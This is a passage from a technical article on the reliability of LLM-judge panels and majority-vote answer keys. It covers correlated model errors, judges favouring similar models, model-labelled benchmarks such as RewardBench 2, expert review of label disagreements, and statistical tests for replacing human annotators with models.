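The wording of the task could also create shared "errors". The workers chose between "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither, while the models chose between entailment, contradiction and neutral. On 26 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, the panel answered contradiction, which is the right label for only 16.5 percent of all items. If models apply that word more loosely than workers apply "definitely incorrect", they will all differ from the crowd in the same direction. The reworded prompt made little difference, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

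Ambiguity can't fully explain the low number of effective votes, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes, and on RewardBench they amounted to fewer than two.

Li and colleagues avoid having to choose a single right label by measuring how closely the panel's votes match the distribution of human answers. If 60 people choose entailment and 40 choose neutral, a panel that splits six to four matches them perfectly. By this measure, the 32 models came as close to the human distribution as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. These numbers are somewhat higher than the effective votes but still very small for a panel of 32.

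### The average member and the best member

Verga and colleagues, who proposed panels in 2024, mostly compared theirs with GPT-4, which wasn't a member, and listed each member's score. Kohli instead describes them as comparing panels with their average member, which a panel beats easily, and finds that a panel rarely beats its best member. The table compares panels with both their average and best members. Verga and colleagues' figures are kappas, and the others are accuracies in percent. The averages in the first four rows are calculated from the members' individual scores.

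| Panel | Test | Average member | Panel | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verga and colleagues, 3 models | Natural Questions | 0.736 | 0.763 | 0.749 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.885 | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.873 |
| Kohli, 9 models | MNLI | 67.5 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| | SNLI | – | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| | AlphaNLI | – | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Li and colleagues, 32 models | MNLI | 66.0 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
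| | SNLI | 81.2 | 86.5 | 85.3 |
| | AlphaNLI | 90.6 | 93.0 | 93.5 |

The panel beats its average member in every possible comparison, and narrowly beats its best member in four of nine cases. The average member's score is what an evaluator can expect from picking one judge at random. The panel improves on that because the other members outvote some of each judge's individual mistakes. The best member is harder to beat because weaker judges can outvote it when it is right, and they do so more often if they make the same mistakes. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was 6.5 points more accurate than its panel. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the MNLI panel slightly more accurate.

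Other panels have done no better against their best members:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87 percent of them chose the same wrong option.
- In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was 89.61 percent accurate, 0.06 points above the best single judge.
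- In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge, and trailed it by up to 12.8 points.

All these comparisons use reference labels to identify the best judge, but an evaluator who relies on a vote doesn't have those labels. They also usually score the winner on the same items used to pick it, which favours it slightly, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* acknowledges. On 1,000 items, this bias could easily reverse a difference of 0.2 points, but not one of 6.5.

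An evaluator also cannot safely assume that the best judge on one task will be the best on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of Kohli's judges on SNLI, but on MNLI, which has the same format and the same three labels, it was 68.3 percent accurate, 3.7 points below the panel. Among the 32 models that Li and colleagues tested, Grok 4.6 agreed least with people on MNLI and most on AlphaNLI.

Human labels can improve the panel too. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with judges that ranked between 15th and 32nd but made different mistakes. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points on all four datasets they tried. They chose the replacements using the same items they used to measure the gain, so the benefit on new items may be smaller.

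## Which language models make the same mistakes, and whom this favours

Evaluators need to know which models are likely to make the same mistakes, both when choosing a panel of judges whose mistakes differ and when scoring models against a vote. Models that share a developer, base model or training set are more likely to make the same mistakes, but strong models with no known connection also share many.

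### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards. They took 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, from Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models. They took 71 models, some proprietary, and 14,042 questions with four options from Stanford's Helm.

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Models picking among the wrong options at random would match on 33 percent of these questions on Helm and 13 percent on Hugging Face, but the real pairs matched on 60 and 42 percent on average.

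Two models that have nothing in common can still make the same mistakes more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the benchmark also inflate the count, since two models that both pick the truly correct option are then counted as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to right than others and so attract the more accurate models. The differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the average across pairs.

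Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, stand out for making the same mistakes. Both were wrong on the same 3,100 or so of Helm's questions, about 22 percent, and they gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature of a pair of models adds to the rate at which they give the same answer when both are wrong. The estimates come from a regression fitted to all the pairs on each leaderboard.

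| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On Helm, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared developer. On Hugging Face, the three features are closer in importance, probably because that leaderboard has many adapted versions of a few base models. A shared architecture there partly reflects descent from the same base model, though the Llama group also includes models from other developers that use the same design, such as Falcon3 and DeepSeek's 67B chat model.

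Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on a task without fixed options. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and people rated a quarter of the combinations. For a typical pair of models, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was higher between models that tracked the human ratings well, and having the same developer made no statistically significant difference.

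### One model's answers as the key

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. They chose the most accurate model from each developer on Helm and the most accurate of each architecture on Hugging Face. Each key gave scores that were too high to models less accurate than the one that supplied the answers, especially those from the same developer, and scores that were too low to more accurate models.

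Suppose the model that supplies the answer key is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and the model being scored is wrong on 15 of those 20. The scored model loses five points for the questions it alone got right, and gains a point for each of the 15 on which it gave the same wrong answer as the key. If the two match on a third of their shared errors, the gain is also five points and the score is correct. If they match on 60 percent, the average on Helm, the model gains nine points and its score is four points too high. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the related vision-language model Llama 3.2 90B match on 97 percent, which would make the score almost ten points too high. A perfect model would lose 20 points, because it would share no errors with the key.

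Another of their regressions predicts how often two models give the same answer to a question, whether right or wrong. This agreement rate is the score one model gets when the other's answers are used as the key. With accuracy held constant, a model on the Hugging Face leaderboard scores 5.3 points higher against a key from another model by the same developer, and 6.0 points higher against a key from a model with the same architecture. On HELM, the increase for a shared developer is only 1.2 points.

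These gains are averages, and near-copies gain far more. Palmyra X v3 is 78 percent accurate on Helm, but against text-unicorn's answers it would score above 99.8 percent, like the two copies in the earlier three-voter panel. An evaluator who knew only the two companies' names would have no reason to expect this.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

In these experiments the judge only supplied answers. Evaluators more often ask a judge to decide whether another model's answer is right. Some leaderboards that do this exclude the judge from their rankings to avoid favouritism. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether that precaution is enough.

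They first needed a measure of how alike two models are that accuracy alone doesn't inflate. Theirs, called CAPA, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For questions with *n* options, the expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*n* − 1), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option. This is the agreement formula for independent errors, adjusted for more than two options. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0.6, the models should agree on four-option questions 41 percent of the time. If they agree 65 percent of the time instead, their similarity is 0.40. A similarity of zero means that they agree no more than independent models would.

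CAPA also uses probabilities to calculate observed agreement, so two models that split their confidence 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between two options count as nearly alike even though their top answers differ. Like Kim and colleagues' measure, CAPA treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, so it overstates similarity when models favour some wrong options over others.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, once with answer options and once without. They calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. A model's score from each judge was the share of its answers that the judge marked right.

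Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate because, all else being equal, a better model is more like a capable judge and deserves a higher score. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant. They tended to be lower for larger judges. In the Llama 3.1 family, for example, the correlation was 0.65 for the 8B judge and 0.45 for the 70B one.

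One comparison shows how shared mistakes can reverse a ranking. When given answer options, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41 percent of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 51 percent. But when the models answered in free text, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's.

The evidence for bias is good but incomplete. Goel and colleagues controlled for multiple-choice accuracy, which is not quite the same as the quality of free-text answers, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect real quality. They also point out that they have shown correlation, not causation. Showing causation would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

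They also sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. Within each group they compared only models from different developers, and similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same thing, but both studies used the same leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used different data. The Helm results are a more useful check.

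### Two kinds of judge, the same errors

If models trained in similar ways make similar mistakes, an evaluator might look for a judge that works differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this approach with Jev, which the Brazilian search study had used as a relevance judge, and Perplexity's Decider. Both are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The paper compared them with three ordinary language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. These covered chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies, essays by English learners and several kinds of dialogue.

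On all seven sets that used graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For ratings of assistant replies, agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, on a chance-corrected measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

For each decision model, the researchers then took the 12 most confident errors in each of the seven sets, 84 per model, and checked how the three language models had answered. For Jev, the language models repeated the wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0 percent). The researchers estimated that 50.3 percent would match by chance, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. This estimate allows for the language models all being stricter than people. For the Decider, the language models repeated 86.5 percent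 of the errors, against 47.9 percent expected by chance.

When the researchers replaced the three judges with a more capable, higher-priced model from each company, the new judges still repeated 94.8 percent of Jev's confident errors. An evaluator who used any of these judges' verdicts as an answer key would therefore mark most of those errors as correct.

The overlap also makes it less useful to save money by having a cheap judge handle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to an expensive one. This can improve on the expensive judge's accuracy only in cases that the cheap judge gets right and the expensive one gets wrong. With Jev going first and the cheaper language models as backup, the best such arrangement was 2.7 points better than the best single judge, even with the confidence threshold chosen on the test items.

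The Decider was an exception on the learners' essays, where the language models repeated its confident errors no more often than expected by chance. They were also wrong on every one of those items, but most of their ratings were even further below the human label than the Decider's.

### Why the judges might err together

The study offers several explanations and concludes that its data can't distinguish between them. Which one is right matters to an evaluator, because under some of them the judges' shared answer may not be a mistake.

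*Shared training* has some direct support. The Decider's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the three language-model judges, to label synthetic examples. The developer doesn't state how many examples it labelled, but the Decider could have learned some of that family's mistakes from them. The training data of Jev and the language models are secret, so nobody can check them for the same link.

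Jev's developer warns that Jev can read too literally, especially when handling negation or deciding what a criterion covers. The researchers told the language models to pay attention to both, but the models still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. A reading problem specific to Jev is therefore unlikely to explain these errors, though all the judges could be reading the criteria more literally than people do.

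Unstated conventions could explain why most judges were harsher than people. The human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, and the judges had rewritten rubrics. On the learners' essays, people put 36 percent of their ratings at the two highest levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most about 4 percent there. Raters may have learned to reserve the low grades for severe problems, a convention the rubric never mentions. But the Decider was given the same rubric and, in one of its modes, matched the human labels on 51.0 percent of the essay ratings, about as often as the raters matched one another (51.4 percent). The researchers reached the same explanation after looking at the errors and propose testing it by giving the rubric to untrained people.

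In the sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. The label on such an item can depend on a rounding rule. For example, nearly half of the essay labels fell exactly between two levels. The Decider's average essay rating was 0.46 levels too low if those labels were rounded up, and almost exactly right if they were rounded down. However, the judges also repeated Jev's errors on some items where all the raters agreed.

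Conventions and rater disagreement can't explain the results on multiple-choice questions, where no rater assigned a grade. The more likely causes there are tempting wrong options, mistakes in the benchmark and shared training. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that training plays a part. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain why similarity rises with accuracy. The rise was steeper among models further trained to follow instructions, and models with an unusual architecture, Mamba, did not seem different enough to be an exception.

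### What a mixed panel protects against

Taking models from different developers, the usual way to make a panel diverse, deals with one kind of bias better than another.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) had judges from four language model families compare pairs of answers written by models from those families. After correcting for measurement error, it found that judges from every family favoured their own family's answers. Much of the effect was related to the probability the judge assigned to the text, which suggests that judges partly reward writing that resembles their own.

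*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts, and those built on each family ranked that family's answers slightly higher than the other reward models did. A panel with one judge from each family therefore spreads the bias out, and a judge unrelated to any of the scored models avoids it.

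Models from the same company are only slightly more likely to make the same mistakes. On Helm, a common developer added 2.2 points to an average match rate of 60 percent. Sharing a company also mattered little in Kohli's panel. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, 20 imaginary firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model chosen at random. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been independent and random. Some of those applicants were no doubt poor fits, so the figure doesn't measure only shared error. Using models from a single company raised it only a little, while using the same model at every firm raised it much more.

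An evaluator should not count models from five developers as five independent votes. It is better to measure how often candidate judges are wrong together, on a sample with trusted labels, and choose accordingly. However, the errors of accurate models overlap most, so a panel chosen only for low overlap will tend to contain weaker judges. Near-copies are easier to deal with because an evaluator can find them without labels. Two models that agree on 99.9 percent of items provide almost the same information as one, whether or not they are right, and should share one vote.

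### A benchmark labelled by two models

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues built to test reward models and language-model judges, is a current example of an answer key with these problems. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one good answer and three bad ones, and the judge has to pick the good one. The labels for the 475 prompts in its Factuality part come from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

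GPT-4o sorted answers from nine models into accurate and inaccurate. For each prompt, the researchers combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones and had Claude pick the most accurate of the four. They discarded the prompt if Claude did not pick the answer GPT-4o had labelled accurate, which removed about 30 percent of prompts.

Because this filter catches GPT-4o's mistakes only when Claude doesn't repeat them, the key still rewards any judge that shares the mistakes both models made. In Kohli's panel, GPT-4o and a later Claude Sonnet had the second-highest error correlation of the 36 pairs, at 0.59. Kohli chose the older RewardBench because RewardBench 2 would have scored some judges against judgments from models in their own families. The nine models that wrote the answers also included GPT-4o and an earlier Claude, which may have caused favouritism toward a familiar style.

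Malik and colleagues' results contain a possible sign of the bias. They trained reward models on two sets of human or machine preferences between answers. GPT-4o chose all the preferences in the Tulu set, while the Skywork set drew on existing collections. The table gives percent accuracy on two parts of the benchmark, Factuality and Focus. The Focus labels don't depend on a model's verdict, because the bad answers respond to a deliberately altered prompt.

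| Reward model built on | Factuality, GPT-4o's preferences | Factuality, Skywork | Focus, GPT-4o's preferences | Focus, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 93.7 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 72.6 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 89.3 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 72.4 | 60.2 | 72.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 76.2 | 92.3 |

Models trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored 8 to 13 points higher on the labels that GPT-4o helped to make, and 7 to 22 points lower on Focus. They may have learned GPT-4o's idea of accuracy, right or wrong. Malik and colleagues attribute the result to the Tulu data teaching the models more about facts, and the scores fit both explanations.

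Other results suggest that the bias is limited. Claude Sonnet 3.7 picked the labelled answer only 73.3 percent of the time when tested as a judge, although every label had needed its approval, so its verdicts must depend heavily on how the question is asked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in the labels, scored slightly higher, at 75.5 percent. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7 percent, but three judges from other developers beat it. Of the benchmark's six parts, Factuality also best predicted which reward models would be good at choosing the best of 16 answers on other tests, so its labels must contain much real information.

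Researchers still use these labels to compare judges. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 cases from each of five parts of RewardBench 2, including Factuality, to develop written guidance for language-model judges, then tests the judges on the rest. If the guidance reproduces mistakes that GPT-4o and Claude share, those mistakes will count as improvements on the test.

For the benchmark's mathematics questions, Malik and colleagues also started from a vote. They had several models answer each question five times and took the most common answer as correct. They then checked all of these questions by hand, but only a sample for Factuality.

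## Expert labels as the yardstick, and how few of them are enough

Hand checks like those of Malik and colleagues help only if people make fewer mistakes than the programs they check. In most of the cases so far, evaluators assumed this and counted every disagreement with the human labels as a mistake by the vote. But human labels contain errors too, and are sometimes less accurate than the vote. An evaluator who can pay for a few hundred of them has to decide which items people should label and how far to trust their labels.

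### Spam filters and the people who label spam

Evaluators of spam filters often rely on labels from the people who received the messages. Cormack and Kolcz (2009) accept such labels as training data, even with errors, but see a problem with using them to score filters, because the label errors add to a filter's measured error rate and may hide its true one.

Label errors distort comparisons more as filters improve. Suppose 2 percent of the labels are wrong, and two filters misclassify 0.5 and 0.25 percent of messages, independently of the label errors. Their measured error rates are 2.48 and 2.24 percent. The first filter makes twice as many mistakes as the second, but its measured error rate is only about a tenth higher.

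Cormack and Kolcz used two natural sources of labels to develop automatic and semi-automatic corrections that measured the filters' true error rates much more precisely. Jung and Lease report that the labels derived from the filters had fewer errors than the users' labels, and fewer even than labels from experts who had exhaustively reviewed the messages. They add that the method is hard to transfer to other tasks because it compares the filters' performance in pairs.

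A majority vote can be more accurate than human labels when the automatic systems are more accurate than the people. This is probably true of spam filtering, because filters had become very accurate, while people sorting thousands of messages get tired and skim. It is unlikely in gene tagging, where most of the taggers that Hahn and colleagues tested missed more names than they found.

### Language models as proofreaders

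*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) looks for wrong labels in existing benchmarks. It uses four datasets from TRUE, where each item pairs a source text with a generated text and a label records whether the generated text is consistent with the source. In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label, "inconsistent", is wrong.

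The researchers drew 160 items from each dataset and had four models (GPT-4, PaLM2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) label them, each with four differently worded prompts. They averaged the probabilities from all 16 combinations of model and prompt and took the more probable label as the models' joint answer. Where that answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item separately without seeing either label, then discussed their disagreements. They kept the original label for all other items.

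| Dataset | Task | Panel disagreed with label (%) | Label errors found (% of items) | Disagreements won by the panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4 | 16.9 | 43 |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 34.4 | 21.2 | 62 |
| VitaminC | fact checking | 17.5 | 8.1 | 46 |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5 | 6.2 | 28 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Over all four datasets, the panel disagreed with 182 of the 640 labels, and the experts sided with the panel on 84 of those 182. So the original labels contained many errors, but the experts sided with them in slightly more than half of the disputed cases.

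The panel's confidence helped separate the two outcomes. When it gave more than 95 percent probability to a label that contradicted the original, the original was wrong more than two thirds of the time. Nahum and colleagues found the same trend on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries rated by both crowd workers and experts. They treated the crowd's ratings as the original labels and found that the more confident the panel was, the more often its rating was closer than the crowd's to the experts' rating.

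The experts are also an imperfect standard. They gave the same label to only 76 percent of the items they reviewed, rising to 93 percent after discussion. Disputed items are likely to be hard, so some of the 84 corrections are probably debatable.

Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models against the original and the corrected labels and ranked the models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen consistent text than to a randomly chosen inconsistent one. The table shows six of the nine.

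| Model | In the panel? | Accuracy, original labels (%) | Accuracy, corrected labels (%) | Rank, original | Rank, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 73 | 83 | 3 | 1 |
| PaLM2 | yes | 71 | 81 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3 | yes | 52 | 55 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | no | 74 | 83 | 4 | 4 |
| DeBERTa, first trained on inference tasks | no | 87 | 87 | 1 | 2 |
| DeBERTa | no | 76 | 73 | 2 | 8 |

GPT-4o had no vote but gained almost as much as GPT-4, so the gains don't come simply from scoring models against labels they voted on. The two DeBERTa models are much smaller, and the researchers had fine-tuned them on other items from the same four datasets. They probably learned some of the original annotators' habits, as the CALBC taggers learned patterns in the vote, and lost that advantage when the labels changed.

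Nahum and colleagues conclude that many of the models' apparent errors were errors in the labels, and the experts' blind verdicts support this. It is harder to tell how good the models are, because of how the researchers chose the items for review.

### The errors nobody reviews

With two possible labels, the original label and the panel agree whenever both are wrong, so the item never reaches the experts. The review therefore catches only errors that the panel did not share. Each correction turns a panel "error" into a correct answer, so the review can raise the panel's score but never lower it. In Nahum and colleagues' sample, the panel agreed with the original labels on 72 percent of items and with the corrected ones on 85 percent.

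Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items with two possible labels. The original labels are wrong on 100 items and the panel is wrong on 150, with 60 items in common. The two therefore disagree on 130 items, 40 where only the label is wrong and 90 where only the panel is wrong. Experts review those 130 items without error and correct the 40 wrong labels. The table compares the panel with a perfect annotator and with an outside annotator that is as accurate as the panel but whose errors are independent.

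| Answer key | Wrong labels in the key | Panel's score (%) | Equally accurate outsider (%) | Perfect annotator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 100 | 87.0 | 78.0 | 90.0 |
| After experts review the disagreements | 60 | 91.0 | 80.8 | 94.0 |
| After experts review everything | 0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 |

The partial review improves the key but makes the panel's score less accurate. The score was 2 points too high against the original labels and is now 6 points too high. The panel's lead over the equally accurate outsider has grown from 9 points to about 10.

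Reviewing only the disagreements overstates the panel's accuracy by exactly the share of items on which the panel and the label are both wrong, and understates the rate of label errors by the same amount. Here that group contains 60 of the 1,000 items, so the bias is 6 points, whereas independent errors would produce only 15 such items and a bias of 1.5 points.

In the benchmark study, the panel and the original labels agreed on 458 of 640 items, and it is unknown how many of those labels are wrong. If one in twenty were, the overall rate of label errors would be about 17 percent instead of 13, and the panel's accuracy would be 81 percent instead of 85. Nahum and colleagues note that the models may have seen these public datasets in training. They argue that the models would then have repeated the label errors, so the study would have found fewer of them. They are right about the count of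 errors, but a model that repeated a memorised wrong label would also be marked correct, so its score would be too high.

This can be fixed by having experts also check a random sample of the items on which everyone agrees. In the example there are 870 such items. A random 100 of them would contain about seven wrong labels, which gives an estimate of 60 hidden errors with a standard error of about 22. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the panel's 91 percent is too high, and the experts label only 230 items in total instead of 1,000. The BioCreative organisers also sent experts the most disputed material, but those experts labelled whole articles, so they also checked genes on which the teams agreed.

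Expert labels on a random sample of items can also correct scores computed against a vote. Suppose an annotator matches the vote on 84 percent of 10,000 items. On 200 random items with expert labels, it matches the vote on 85 percent and the experts on 79 percent. Scoring against the vote overstates its accuracy by six points on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 78 percent. If the vote is wrong on a tenth of the items, this estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 for the 200 expert labels alone. Reaching 2.2 points without the vote would take about 350 expert labels. The gain is larger when the vote is more accurate, because only the items on which the vote is wrong add uncertainty.

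### Testing whether a model can stand in for a person

Some evaluators need to decide whether they can use a language model instead of hiring another annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test assumes that no expert gold labels exist and uses a small group of human annotators as the reference.

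1. Draw 50 to 100 items at random. Have at least three people and the model label them.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. Find the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and the proportion on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
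4. Test whether the model's proportion is significantly higher than the person's proportion minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is. The researchers set it at 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

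Step 2 uses a leave-one-out reference. The test compares the model with each remaining person and averages the results, much as Jung and Lease's round-robin method does. It doesn't combine their labels into a single majority label, which would be impossible when only two people remain and disagree. Still, Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under this test always gives the majority label of the whole group. Neither the model nor the person set aside has a vote in the reference, so neither gains from self-voting.

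The allowance can decide the outcome. Suppose there are 100 items, and the model agrees with the others better than the person does on 12 of them, worse on 18, and equally well on 70. The model's proportion is 0.82 and the person's is 0.88. The model wins with an allowance of 0.2 (*p* of about 0.006) but not with 0.1 (*p* of about 0.23). Since the larger allowance is for experts and the smaller one for crowd workers, the same model could replace an expert but not a crowd worker. Calderon and colleagues justify the larger allowance by the higher price of experts, but an evaluator who needs expert accuracy might reasonably want a smaller one.

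At least one of the six models passed on nine of the ten datasets, though sometimes only with examples in the prompt. A raw agreement score alone doesn't determine whether a model passes. On a task of sorting word associations into 16 types, GPT-4o matched the human majority on 38 percent of items and passed, because pairs of people agreed on only 33 percent. On MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68 percent and failed. MT-Bench had only about two expert labels per item, so the test there was also based on less evidence.

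The outcome depends on what people are labelling. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed the test for colour features but struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border.

The researchers repeated the test with random sets of three annotators to see how many items it needs. With an allowance of 0.2, the best model usually passed before 100 items, and before 50 on half of the datasets. With an allowance of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 items. Each item needs at least three human labels, so a full test takes a few hundred labels.

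The test can also evaluate a majority vote, the case that matters most for pseudo-gold labels. Calderon and colleagues tried three ensembles, each a majority vote over several models and prompts, on five datasets with 100 items and three annotators. Only one of the 15 results reached an average winning rate of one half. A single model with four examples in its prompt reached that rate on three of the five datasets. Most answer keys built from those votes would therefore have failed the test as a substitute for one more human annotator.

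Passing supports only the claim that a model is about as good as one member of the group. A majority of independent, equally good annotators is more accurate than any one of them, so a model that is only as good as one of them makes a worse answer key than their combined labels.

### When different people label different items

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label many of the items. In crowdsourced datasets, workers often label only a handful of items each, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapt the test to such data in *ALTRA-TEST*. Of the 20 datasets they collected, 11 don't meet the requirements of the older test.

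The new test compares agreement within groups instead of comparing individuals. The researchers take a random resample of the dataset and draw three of the human labels for each item. They then make a second set for each item by replacing one of the three with the model's label. They use Krippendorff's alpha, computed over all the items, to measure agreement in the human sets and in the mixed sets. They repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the repetitions, the mixed alpha falls short of the human alpha by less than a margin.

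The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If people reach an alpha of 0.6, the margin is 0.04, and the alpha of the mixed sets has to stay above about 0.56. The margin is larger when people agree less, which suits subjective tasks but makes the test too easy when people barely agree. In simulations with a human alpha below 0.05, a model that labelled at random passed 62 to 92 percent of the time. It never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

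The margin was calibrated on simulated data with known right answers. Models more accurate than the simulated people passed 88 percent of the time with 100 items and 98 percent of the time with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5 percent of the time. About 100 items with at least three human labels each are therefore often enough.

On real data, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The second figure slightly overstates how well the models did, because a weak model with up to five prompts has more chances to pass by luck. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but on four other datasets, including one about how persuasive an argument is, no model passed.

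One image dataset also has trusted labels, so it can be used to check the test itself. People were right on 94 percent of its images on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Elsewhere, the old and new tests gave different verdicts in 26 of the 94 cases in which Omar and colleagues could apply both, and without trusted labels nobody can tell which was right.

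The test swaps only one annotator for a model at a time, so passing it doesn't show that models could replace all the annotators. In the dataset of inference items from Nie and colleagues, which Kohli also used, three people drawn from the hundred annotators had an alpha of 0.28. Swapping one of them for a model left alpha at that level or higher for 8 of the 11 models. But Kohli found that models' errors on these items overlap far more than people's do, so swapping all three people for three models would lose much of the independence that makes a vote useful.

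Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators, because it relies only on agreement. To simulate such errors, they gave each item a tempting wrong label, which annotators chose half the time when they erred. The test worked as well as before when the model shared this tendency, but when only the annotators had it, the pass rate for better models fell to 91 percent.

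That is a small loss, but the simulation had no items that mislead most people, since even its noisiest annotators gave the right label at least half the time on every item. Misleading items, like the one in ten that misled every voter in the earlier panel, raise a group's alpha, and no number of extra labels from similar people will reveal them.

### Tracking whether the judges share a bias

An evaluator could use a model of shared bias to decide when further agreement is no longer informative. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) does this for one item at a time. Once an item has a label, the system can accept the label, ask another judge whether it is right, get a new label, send the item to a more reliable arbitrator, or leave it unresolved. Each step carries a penalty, as does a wrong final label. The system looks several steps ahead and picks the action with the lowest expected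 total penalty.

Most methods estimate only the probability that a label is correct. JABER estimates a probability for each combination of two facts, whether the label is correct and whether a bias that favours it, such as a preference for longer answers, is affecting the judges. Without the bias, a judge supports a label with probability *σ*(*w*) if it is correct and *σ*(−*w*) if it is wrong, where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) and *w* measures how reliable the judge is. The bias adds *d* inside the brackets, so these probabilities become *σ*(*w* + *d*) and *σ*(−*w* + *d*).

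Take *w* = 1 and *d* = 2. Suppose the label has a 60 percent chance of being correct at the start, and the bias has a 30 percent chance of being active. Five judges in a row then support the label.

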